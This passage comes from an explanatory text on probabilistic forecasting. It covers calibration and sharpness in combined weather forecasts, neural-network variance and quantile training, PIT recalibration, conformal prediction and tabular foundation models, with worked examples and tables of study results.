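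The method has nevertheless become standard. ECMWF tested several correction methods on its ensemble and got the best results with this one for each weather variable. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues proposed another correction in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (2005), published in the same year as the original study. It centres a distribution on each member's bias-corrected forecast and takes a weighted average of these distributions.

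### Why averaging calibrated forecasts costs sharpness

A forecaster can also gain information from other forecasters. The most common way to combine several distributions is to average them, which statisticians call a linear pool. But Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated probabilities for an event is miscalibrated and lacks sharpness.

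Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to whole distributions. The argument uses PIT values:

1. The averaged distribution function at the outcome is the average of the individual functions at the outcome. So if two forecasters' PIT values are 0.95 and 0.6, an equal average has a PIT of 0.775.
2. Each calibrated forecaster's PIT values are uniform, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083.
3. The average of two quantities with the same variance has a lower variance, unless they always move together. For two calibrated forecasters, that would require the same PIT every time.
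4. The average's PIT values therefore cluster around the middle. The histogram has a hump, so the combined distribution is too wide.

The same holds for any number of forecasters and any positive weights. The average is too wide because the disagreement between forecasters adds to its spread, even though they may disagree only because each knows something the others don't.

### Two forecasters with one signal each

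Suppose the outcome is A + B + noise, where the three terms are independent draws from N(0, 1). One forecaster sees only A and issues N(A, 2), because B and the noise each add a variance of 1. The other sees only B and issues N(B, 2). Each forecast is the outcome's conditional distribution given what that forecaster sees, so both are auto-calibrated.

The equal average of their distributions is centred on (A + B)/2. Its variance is 2, the variance of each forecast, plus (A − B)²/4 for the distance between their centres. The average value of (A − B)² is 2, so the mean variance is 2.5. The error of the centre is (A + B)/2 plus the noise, and this error has a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The averaged distribution is therefore much wider than the error of its centre justifies.

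| Forecast | Distribution | Mean variance | Squared error of centre | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | N(0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 90% | 0.977 |
| One signal | N(A, 2) | 2 | 2 | 90% | 0.798 |
| Average of the two forecasts | half N(A, 2), half N(B, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 96% | 0.708 |
| Same centre, correct spread | N((A + B)/2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90% | 0.691 |
| Both signals | N(A + B, 1) | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.564 |

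The average is less sharp than either forecaster's distribution but scores better than both, because its centre is more accurate. Narrowing it to the correct spread improves the CRPS only slightly. Most of the remaining gain comes from adding A and B instead of averaging them, which uses both signals fully. If both forecasters issue N(2, 2), averaging their forecasts gives N(2, 2), but the true distribution given the two signals is N(4, 1), because the forecasters have independent reasons to expect a high value.

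The effect is also large for yes-or-no events. Gneiting and Ranjan use a similar set-up, and their event corresponds to an outcome above 0 in this one. If both forecasters give the event a 70% probability, its probability given both signals is 93%.

Ideally, forecasters would pool their information, but often they can't or won't share it. It may be confidential, or an expert may be unable to say what her judgment rests on. How far the combined forecast should move beyond the individual ones depends on how much their information overlaps. If both forecasters in the example had seen the same signal, N(2, 2) would be correct. An evaluator who doesn't know the overlap can estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. With two separate signals, as in the example, regressing the outcome on the two central forecasts would give each a weight of 1 and leave a variance of 1, which matches the ideal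 forecast. A linear pool can't do this because its weights must add up to 1.

### The beta-transformed pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average the forecasts and then recalibrate the result. The beta-transformed pool is

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y))

where the weights add up to 1 and B is the distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters α and β. The forecaster estimates the weights and both parameters together by minimising the log score on past cases. If α and β are both 1, B changes nothing. If both are above 1, B pushes low probabilities towards 0 and high ones towards 1, which narrows the distribution.

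With α = β = 1.5, for example, B turns 5% into 1.9% and 95% into 98.1%. The average's 90% interval therefore becomes a 96% interval, which is almost exactly its true coverage in the two-signal example. But when α and β are equal, the pool has the same median as the average. So when both forecasters issue N(2, 2), the pooled distribution is narrower but still centred on 2, not 4.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the method in a simulation with three forecasters who share one signal and each have one private signal. They then applied it to two-day forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, turning each of eight ensemble members into a normal distribution, fitting the combinations on 500 days, and evaluating them on 559 later days. They also tried a spread-adjusted pool, which shrinks each distribution around its median by a common factor before averaging. The spread in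 the table is the square root of the average variance.

| Forecast | Simulation: spread | Simulation: log score | Seattle: spread (°C) | Seattle: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 1.73 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Average | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.62 | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.57 | 1.89 | 1.77 | 1.96 |

In both cases the average was the least sharp of the four forecasts but still scored better than the best single one. The adjusted pools were sharper and better calibrated than the average, and scored better still. In the simulation, the variance of the PIT values, ideally 0.083, was 0.066 for the average and 0.084 for the beta-transformed pool. In Seattle it rose only from 0.057 to 0.072, so even the adjusted forecasts were somewhat too wide. A simulated forecaster with all the signals would have had a spread of 1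 and an expected log score of 1.42, so the pools recovered only a small part of the three forecasters' combined information.

The correction isn't always worthwhile. Averaging can help forecasters who are overconfident, because the extra width offsets their narrow distributions. With little past data, estimating α and β may add more error than the correction removes, and Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that the plain average may then be better. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the average of two models was only slightly too wide, and the beta transformation improved the log score by 0.001. A single model that combined both models' features improved it by 0.004.

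Also, the two parameters can correct only part of the miscalibration. Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions*, point out that Gneiting and Ranjan's guarantee covers only the variance of the PIT values, not the shape of their histogram. Bassetti et al. replace the single beta distribution with a mixture of several, which can approximate any continuous correction.

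### A neural network trained to be sharper

Forecasters now often use neural networks to correct ensemble forecasts. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) starts from the observation that such corrections improve the scores but widen the intervals. The study used ECMWF's 51-member temperature forecasts for 122 stations in five European countries, up to five days ahead. The networks were trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from 2018. Each network produced the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and training minimised the CRPS plus 0.006 times the width of the central 96.2% interval. The table shows five versions, each trained with and without this width penalty.

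| Network | Width (°C) | Coverage | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, for all stations | 6.98 → 6.11 | 93.6% → 91.4% | 1.020 → 0.993 |
| Larger, for all stations | 6.61 → 5.96 | 94.4% → 92.2% | 0.949 → 0.943 |
| One for each lead time | 6.63 → 6.09 | 94.1% → 92.2% | 0.965 → 0.964 |
| Retrained daily on 40 days | 7.87 → 7.08 | 96.2% → 94.5% | 1.009 → 1.004 |
| One for each station | 6.56 → 6.00 | 93.6% → 91.7% | 0.957 → 0.956 |

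All five networks were far better than the raw ensemble, whose intervals were 4.36 °C wide but contained only 69.6% of outcomes. The penalty narrowed the networks' intervals by 8% to 12% without worsening the CRPS. But coverage fell by about two percentage points in each case, and four of the five networks had already been below the 96.2% target.

Adding a width penalty to the CRPS makes the score improper and rewards overconfidence. Suppose the predicted centre is right, the true standard deviation is 1 and the network predicts a standard deviation of s. The expected CRPS is √(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π, and the penalty is 0.006 × 4.14s. Their sum is lowest when s is about 0.92, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would reduce her penalised score by understating her uncertainty by 8%. Her coverage would fall from 96.2% to 94.2%, but her CRPS would rise by only 0.2%, because the CRPS is very flat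 near its minimum.

Most of the extra sharpness came from worse calibration. If the errors are roughly normal, widening each interval to reach 96.2% coverage leaves the penalised networks' intervals only about 2% to 6% narrower than the others. That difference may be a real gain. The study suggests that the penalty forces the network to find a better centre for each interval, but the root mean squared error improved by less than 0.3% in four versions and by 2.8% in the version retrained daily.

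### AI and physics-based wind forecasts

Since July 2025, ECMWF has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* compares their wind speed forecasts at 9,246 stations around the world, 1 to 15 days ahead. It uses a version of the regression above, with a normal distribution cut off at zero because wind speed can't be negative, and a second method that predicts the quantiles directly. It trains both methods on the previous 60 days and tests them from 13 September to 30 November 2025.

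The raw AI ensemble had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics-based one at all lead times. Both ensembles were too narrow and scored worse than a climatological forecast made from the last 50 observations at each station. After correction, both beat climatology up to day 11. With the regression, the physics-based forecasts were better than the AI forecasts by a statistically significant margin only up to day 4 and on day 15.

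At longer lead times, the correction improved both calibration and sharpness. From day 10, the raw physics-based intervals were wider on average than even the climatological ones. The corrected intervals were narrower than the raw ones and had better coverage. This is possible because a weather model forecasts for a grid cell, and a station may be consistently windier or calmer than its cell. Removing such a bias lets a narrower interval contain more outcomes.

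After correction, the two systems' intervals had almost identical coverage, but the physics-based intervals were slightly narrower at short lead times. This remaining difference appears to reflect a real difference in the information the forecasts contain. The physics-based model also has a finer grid, about 9 km against 30 km, which may account for part of its advantage. The test covers less than three months, and ECMWF has since upgraded both systems.

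### Forecasts of record-breaking heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) compares two other AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It covers forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. A record is any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. The study also corrected the physics-based ensemble by nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, fitted separately for each grid cell on forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The first two rows of the table give improvements over the raw physics-based ensemble for forecasts three days ahead.

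| | Physics-based, raw | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score for records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed per record forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records above every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The third row compares how many records occurred with how many the stated probabilities implied, so 1 is ideal. The raw ensemble gave too little probability to records. The correction overshot, and its probabilities implied about 39% more records than occurred, even though its PIT histogram for all temperatures looked good. The study attributes this to the normal distribution, whose tail seems too heavy for record temperatures. So a correction can improve calibration overall and still leave the probabilities of rare events wrong. (Even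 a calibrated ensemble would miss some records, because the last row only includes days that turned out to be extreme.)

Both AI ensembles were well calibrated for ordinary temperatures and nearly so for records, which suggests that their lower CRPS came from higher resolution rather than from sharpness gained through overconfidence. WeatherNext2 is a useful test because its developers trained it on the CRPS, and Buchweitz and colleagues had warned that this score favours forecasts that are too narrow. Its forecasts of records showed little sign of this problem. WeatherGen's forecasts were slightly too narrow when it predicted a large spread.

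These rankings depend on which temperatures are treated as the truth. The main comparison uses ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Against ERA5, an older reconstruction of past weather, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Only 40% of the records in the main dataset are also records in ERA5. The AI ensembles led again, by a smaller margin, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead, and WeatherGen improved it by 7%.

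## How do machine-learning models learn uncertainty that varies with the input?

Most machine-learning models that predict a quantity output a single number for each case. To make the uncertainty vary with the input, developers add outputs for the spread or for several quantiles and train the model on a proper score, which rewards wide forecasts where the model's errors tend to be large and narrow ones where they are small. Such models are often overconfident on new data, so developers correct the forecasts afterwards. A correction can fix the average coverage but can't identify which cases are uncertain.

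### Predicting a variance

In one common design, a neural network has two outputs for each input x, where x is everything the network receives about the case. One output is the centre μ(x) and the other is the standard deviation σ(x), and the forecast is the normal distribution with those values. Training minimises the log score over past cases, which for a normal forecast is 0.92 plus

ln σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²)

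The training data contain outcomes but no true spreads, so the network must learn the spread from its own errors. The first term of the loss falls as σ shrinks, and the second becomes large when σ is small compared with the error. The table gives the sum of the two terms.

| Error | Stated σ of 1 | Stated σ of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1.60 |

If the network can't distinguish between the cases in a group, it has to assign them all the same σ. With a mean squared error of m for the group, the two terms add up to ln σ + m/(2σ²) on average, which is lowest when σ² = m. In the example of calm and volatile days, a network whose input shows which kind of day it is would learn a σ of 1 °C for calm days and 3 °C for volatile ones. Without that input, it would learn √5 ≈ 2.24 °C for every day.

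Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, explain why this training often produces overconfident forecasts. A large network can fit its training cases almost exactly, so it can lower the loss further by predicting a tiny spread. On new cases its errors are larger, but the predicted spread stays small. The log score severely penalizes too small a spread, but this affects training only when the network makes large errors on its training cases.

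### Predicting quantiles

A network can also predict quantiles directly, without assuming a normal distribution. Its intervals can then be longer on one side than on the other. To learn the τ-quantile, where τ is a probability such as 0.05, developers train the network on the quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q and an outcome y, the loss is

(q − y) × (1{y ≤ q} − τ), where 1{y ≤ q} is 1 if y ≤ q and 0 if not

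Suppose the network predicts that the 5th percentile of tomorrow's minimum temperature is 1 °C. If the minimum is 4 °C, the loss is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. If it is −1 °C, the loss is 0.95 × 2 = 1.90. Each degree below the prediction adds 19 times as much loss as a degree above it, so the average loss is lowest when outcomes above the prediction are 19 times as common as outcomes below it. Then 5% of outcomes fall below the prediction, as they should for the 5th percentile.

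A network that learns the 5th and 95th percentiles produces 90% intervals whose width depends on the input. Adding the two quantile losses and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score at that level. The average quantile loss over all levels is half the CRPS, so a network trained on many levels at once is in effect trained on the CRPS.

### Recalibration through the PIT

Weather centres had long corrected the spread of their ensembles. In 2018, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a correction that works for any model that issues a distribution:

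1. Compute the PIT value F(y) of each past outcome under the model's forecast.
2. For each level p, count the share of PIT values at or below p. Call this share R(p).
3. Fit a smooth or stepwise increasing function to R.
4. Replace every new forecast F(x) by R(F(x)).

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95th percentiles, those values become the 80th percentiles of the corrected forecasts, whose 95th percentiles are higher. The beta-transformed pool in the previous section works the same way, with a beta distribution in place of R.

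Kuleshov and colleagues tested the correction on eight small public datasets. They measured calibration error by summing the squared gaps between stated and observed shares over a set of confidence levels. For a neural network, the error fell on all eight datasets, from 0.12 to 0.03 on average. For a Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two. They also simulated a grocery store that ordered stock based on sales forecasts. The store earned $61,690 with the recalibrated forecasts, compared with $60,894 and $60,082 with two other methods for improving a network's uncertainty.

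Kuleshov and colleagues describe their method as "somewhat of an opposite approach" to maximising sharpness subject to calibration, because it maximises the calibration of a finished model, even if the forecasts become less sharp.

They also showed that the correction needs a good signal from the model. A model that outputs only a central value can be recalibrated from its past errors, but its intervals then have the same width for every input. If the model also outputs σ(x), the recalibration can use the error divided by σ(x), and the widths vary. For normal forecasts, R stretches or shrinks all intervals at a given level by the same factor. If the predicted spread is three times as large on volatile days as on calm ones, that ratio stays the same after the correction.

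### Calibrated spreads that mean nothing

Levi and colleagues objected that this method can calibrate forecasts whose spread is unrelated to the actual errors. The recalibration map R can always make the PIT values uniform on the data used to fit it, so passing the test afterwards does not show that the spread is informative.

They give an example in which no correction is needed. The outcome always comes from N(0, 1). For each forecast, the model draws a random number z from N(0, 1) and issues a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with scale |z|. The PIT values are exactly uniform because the ratio of two independent N(0, 1) draws has a Cauchy distribution with scale 1. However, the spread varies at random and has no relation to the outcome. The 90% interval extends 6.3 × |z| on either side of 0, so it contains the outcome 47% of the time when z is 0.1 and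 practically always when z is 1.

In one experiment, researchers generated 50,000 cases with x between 0.1 and 1 and y drawn from N(x, x²), so the true standard deviation was x. They trained a network to predict y but gave each case a random standard deviation between 1 and 10 instead of a learned one. After PIT recalibration on 6,000 further cases, the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly, although the stated standard deviations were unrelated to the true ones.

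The random spreads have the same fault as the unfocused forecaster in the 2007 simulation, whose errors also cancelled out in the PIT histogram. Levi and colleagues therefore check each level of stated spread separately. They call a model calibrated if, among cases with a stated standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error is σ². In practice the evaluator does the following:

1. Sort the cases by stated σ and divide them into equal groups.
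2. In each group, compare the root mean squared error with the root of the average stated variance.
3. Divide the gap by the stated value and average over the groups.

The result is the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). In the experiment, a well-trained network's errors are about 0.6 in size regardless of the random spread assigned to them, so the ENCE is high.

However, a constant error bar of the right average size has an ENCE of 0. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of the stated spreads, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. In the temperature example, it is 0 for the constant error bar and 0.5 for the varying one. A high coefficient alone doesn't show that the spreads are informative, because random spreads between 1 and 10 have a coefficient of 0.47. An evaluator needs both numbers, because a low ENCE shows that the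 stated spreads are right and a high coefficient shows that they distinguish between cases.

Levi and colleagues also propose a simpler correction that multiplies every stated σ by one factor s. The log score is lowest when s² is the average of (y − μ)²/σ² over the recalibration cases. They tested it on a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. They first trained the network to place the boxes, then froze it and trained only an added output for the spread. They fitted the corrections on about 6,000 road scenes, and the table gives results on about 1,500 others.

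| Box measurement | ENCE, uncorrected | ENCE, one factor | ENCE, PIT recalibration | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

The network had been overconfident, and the best factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. PIT recalibration did about as well as the single factor because, in this case, the network's spreads were informative and only their size was wrong. The objection therefore applies more to the test than to the correction.

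### Weighing calibration against sharpness during training

Developers could also build calibration into the training. Chung, Char and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) that the quantile loss balances calibration and sharpness arbitrarily, and that very flexible models shift the balance towards sharpness. They prove that for any model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, another model has a lower quantile loss and worse calibration. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the data places every quantile exactly on the outcome, so its loss is zero and its intervals have no width. In a simulation, their network's quantile loss on new data was still falling while its calibration on that data got worse, and it ended up sharper than the true distribution.

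That a miscalibrated model can have the better score is no surprise, since the noisily informed forecaster in Pohle's example also beat the calibrated climatological one. But Chung and colleagues want users to choose the balance themselves. Their loss is

(1 − λ) × calibration term + λ × width term

The calibration term depends on the share of outcomes below a predicted quantile. If the share is too small, the term is the average distance by which outcomes exceed the quantile, so minimizing it raises the quantile. If the share is too large, the term is the average distance by which outcomes fall below the quantile, so minimizing it lowers the quantile. The width term is the average distance between the p-quantile and the (1 − p)-quantile, applied only when these intervals contain more outcomes than they should. With λ = 0, training may produce the same long-run distribution for every input.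 Chung and colleagues chose λ by checking calibration in the worst subgroups of the data, and in some training steps they used groups of similar cases instead of random groups.

On ten prediction tasks from a nuclear fusion experiment, the network trained on this loss was better calibrated than one trained on the quantile loss in eight tasks, equal in one and worse in one, but its forecasts were 18% to 63% more spread out. On seven of eight smaller datasets, the best-calibrated method used neither loss. It estimated quantiles from the errors of neighbouring cases and trained a model to reproduce them. It also had a lower quantile loss on new data than the network trained to minimise that loss, which suggests that the network had overfitted. Chung and colleagues report that the usual remedies for overfitting didn't solve the problem.

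In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) argue that proper scores often favour sharpness over calibration. They forecast hourly European electricity prices a day ahead with two kinds of model. One turns several point forecasts into quantiles, and the other is a normalising flow, a network that transforms simple random numbers into draws from the forecast distribution. They measure calibration error as the average gap between the stated and observed shares of outcomes.

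| Model | Trained on | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | quantile loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Quantiles | loss of Chung and colleagues | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Normalising flow | log score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalising flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalising flow | energy score (CRPS for several quantities at once) | 25.08 | 0.156 |

The models trained on proper scores were miscalibrated, and their PIT histograms showed bias or overconfidence. But the loss designed to fix this made calibration and CRPS worse. The comparison isn't quite fair to that loss, because Lettner and colleagues used it with a different network and set λ to 0.5 without tuning it. They also suggest that the loss may not suit prices that depend on their own past and shift with the seasons. The best-calibrated model in the study was trained on the quantile loss, and the flow became better calibrated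 when they replaced one proper score with another. The study shows that training on a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration on new data, but it gives no evidence that a loss aimed at calibration does better.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

Developers can also ignore calibration during training, because they can correct it afterwards. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, develop this idea for classifiers, models that assign probabilities to categories. They split the score into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the score that remains after the best possible recalibration, and it equals uncertainty minus resolution.

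Training passes through the data many times, and developers usually keep the version of the model with the best score on data held back from training. Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their lowest points at different times. Late in training, a network may still be getting better at telling categories apart while it becomes overconfident. The version with the best total score is then a compromise that is optimal for neither. Their procedure is:

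1. After each pass through the data, fit a simple recalibration to the held-back data.
2. Record the score after recalibration, which estimates the refinement error.
3. Keep the version for which this score is lowest, and recalibrate it.

Berta and colleagues recalibrate neural networks with temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of all the probabilities by one number and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. With a factor of 0.5, a probability of 90% for one of two categories becomes 75%, since odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. This doesn't change the order of the cases, so it doesn't change the refinement error of a two-category model. They also analysed a simplified two-category model in which the length of the weight vector sets the model's confidence and its direction sets how well the model separates the categories. In that model, rescaling the vector removes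 all the miscalibration.

In tests with two networks on three image datasets, their procedure gave a lower log score than stopping training at the best total score, even when both models were recalibrated at the end. It also helped on most of 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on small datasets were noisier. The same reasoning fits the single-factor correction of Levi and colleagues, which changes the size of the stated spreads but not which cases have larger ones. A developer can correct the size after training, but the model has to learn the differences between cases during training.

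### Conformal prediction

Unlike the corrections so far, conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a limited amount of data, if the old and new cases are exchangeable. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, is the fixed-width method described earlier. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) notes that this method ignores the input when setting the width. If the developer holds back 99 cases from training, a 90% interval extends a distance Q on either side of the forecast, where Q is the 90th smallest of the model's absolute errors on those cases. A new case's absolute error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old ones, so 90% of the time it is no larger than Q and the interval contains the outcome.

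Normalised conformal prediction varies the interval width by dividing each error by the model's predicted spread before sorting, then multiplying Q by the predicted spread for the new case. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from predicted quantiles instead. For each old case, they measure how far the outcome falls outside the predicted interval, using a negative distance if it falls inside. They then move both ends of every new interval outwards by the 90% point of these distances, or inwards if that point is negative. In their tests, these intervals tended to be shorter than those of other conformal methods.

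Both versions keep the guarantee of average coverage, but how useful their intervals are depends on the model. The table applies them to the temperature example, with 90% intervals and enough old cases that sampling error is negligible.

| Method | Width, calm / volatile days (°C) | Average width (°C) | Coverage, calm / volatile days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 7.7 / 7.7 | 7.7 | 99.99% / 80% |
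| Normalised, stated spreads half the true size | 3.3 / 9.9 | 6.6 | 90% / 90% |
| Quantile-based, quantiles half as far out as they should be | 4.7 / 8.0 | 6.4 | 98% / 82% |
| Normalised, spreads of 1 or 3 °C assigned at random | 10.5 / 10.5 on average | 10.5 | 99.6% / 80% |

The normalised method corrects a model whose spreads are all too small by the same factor. For the same model, the quantile-based method adds the same distance everywhere, which is too much on calm days and too little on volatile ones. It would exactly correct a model whose quantiles were all off by the same distance. With random spreads, average coverage is still the guaranteed 90%, but the intervals are wider than the constant ones and no better matched to each day's volatility. The guarantee therefore doesn't resolve the objection of Levi and colleagues.

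*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) checks for such faults by reporting coverage and width separately for cases with low, medium and high predicted variance.

### Models pretrained on tables

Some recent tabular foundation models predict a whole distribution that varies with the input, without training on the task. These neural networks have already learned from a very large number of tables. The user gives them the rows with known outcomes, and they predict the outcomes of the other rows without changing their weights. TabPFN outputs a histogram for each row, and TabICLv2 outputs many quantiles.

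*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven such models on 81 regression datasets. Without any correction, the models' 90% intervals were narrow and contained close to 90% of outcomes. All seven ranked ahead of the conventional methods on CRPS and four measures of calibration. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had the widest intervals, but they contained far too few outcomes.

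Zhao and colleagues also measured coverage in the "worst slab", a region of inputs selected for its poor coverage. Every model's coverage there was lower than its average coverage, though the gap was small for three of the foundation models. BART, an older method, came close to 90% in the worst slab only because its intervals were much wider and covered too many outcomes elsewhere. Conformal corrections added little to the foundation models, whose average coverage was already about right, and didn't reliably close the gaps between subgroups. *ScoringBench* similarly reports that a conformal correction didn't improve TabICLv2's proper scores across 101 datasets.

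A correction is more useful when raw coverage misses its target. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's raw 95% regions covered between 88.2% and 94.5% of outcomes on eight examples. On the worst of these, the quantile-based conformal method raised coverage from 88.2% to 95.0% and made the regions 36% longer. On another example, four conformal methods all reached about 95% coverage, but the average length of their regions ranged from 1.9 to 22.1, compared with 0.9 for the raw regions.

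The best method can also depend on the amount of training data. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) compared methods on 39 datasets, using between 50 and 20,000 training cases. The foundation models were the strongest ready-made method for predicting whole distributions. Their calibration was especially good with few cases, but with more data, networks trained for each task sometimes did better.

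Developers can train a foundation model further on a chosen score. In *ScoringBench*, an older version of TabPFN had a mean CRPS rank of 18.2 among the models compared, and a copy trained further on a different proper score had a mean rank of 11.1. The improvement was small but consistent across datasets. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* found that training on a score doesn't always give the best result on that same score. Its experiments used a family of scores that raise the distances in the CRPS to a power. The copy trained with a power of 0.5 was among the best under every power tested, including powers on which other copies had been trained.

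### Neural forecasts of time series

Learned distributions can also do much worse than simple ones. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) compares DeepNPTS, a neural network that learns how to sample from past values, with CSP, a method that needs no training. CSP builds each forecast from 100 draws. About half are past values from the same point in the season, such as the same hour of the day. The rest use the value one season ago as a prediction and add a randomly chosen past error from predicting that way.

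The test covered 380 forecast windows of 24 or 30 steps from six datasets, including electricity use, taxi trips and exchange rates. The table gives the results for 95% intervals and the average rank among six methods.

| Method | Coverage | Average CRPS rank |
|---|---|---|
| CSP, with weights that adapt to the data | 0.89 | 3.03 |
| DeepNPTS | 0.66 | 3.60 |
| NPTS, which samples past values and favours recent ones | 0.95 | 4.35 |

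DeepNPTS's misses were clustered. In the worst tenth of the windows, its intervals contained at most 3% of the outcomes. NPTS had exactly the right average coverage, but it had the worst CRPS rank of the six methods because it does not account for the season.

The quantile loss gave a less clear result. Each method did better on three datasets, and DeepNPTS had a slightly lower loss on average (0.388 against 0.405), although CSP came out ahead in a paired test across the windows. Manokhin averaged the loss over the nine levels from 10% to 90%, which left out the tails, where DeepNPTS failed. An evaluator using only these levels could have overlooked the overconfidence, and training on them alone would leave the tails unconstrained.

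Manokhin ran DeepNPTS with a fixed configuration on only ten series per dataset, and limits the conclusion to that configuration. CSP has no conformal guarantee, because consecutive values of a time series are not exchangeable, and its coverage fell six points short of the target. It also draws its errors from a single pool, whether the series is calm or volatile at the time. Manokhin suggests scaling the errors by their recent spread, as normalised conformal prediction does, but did not test this.
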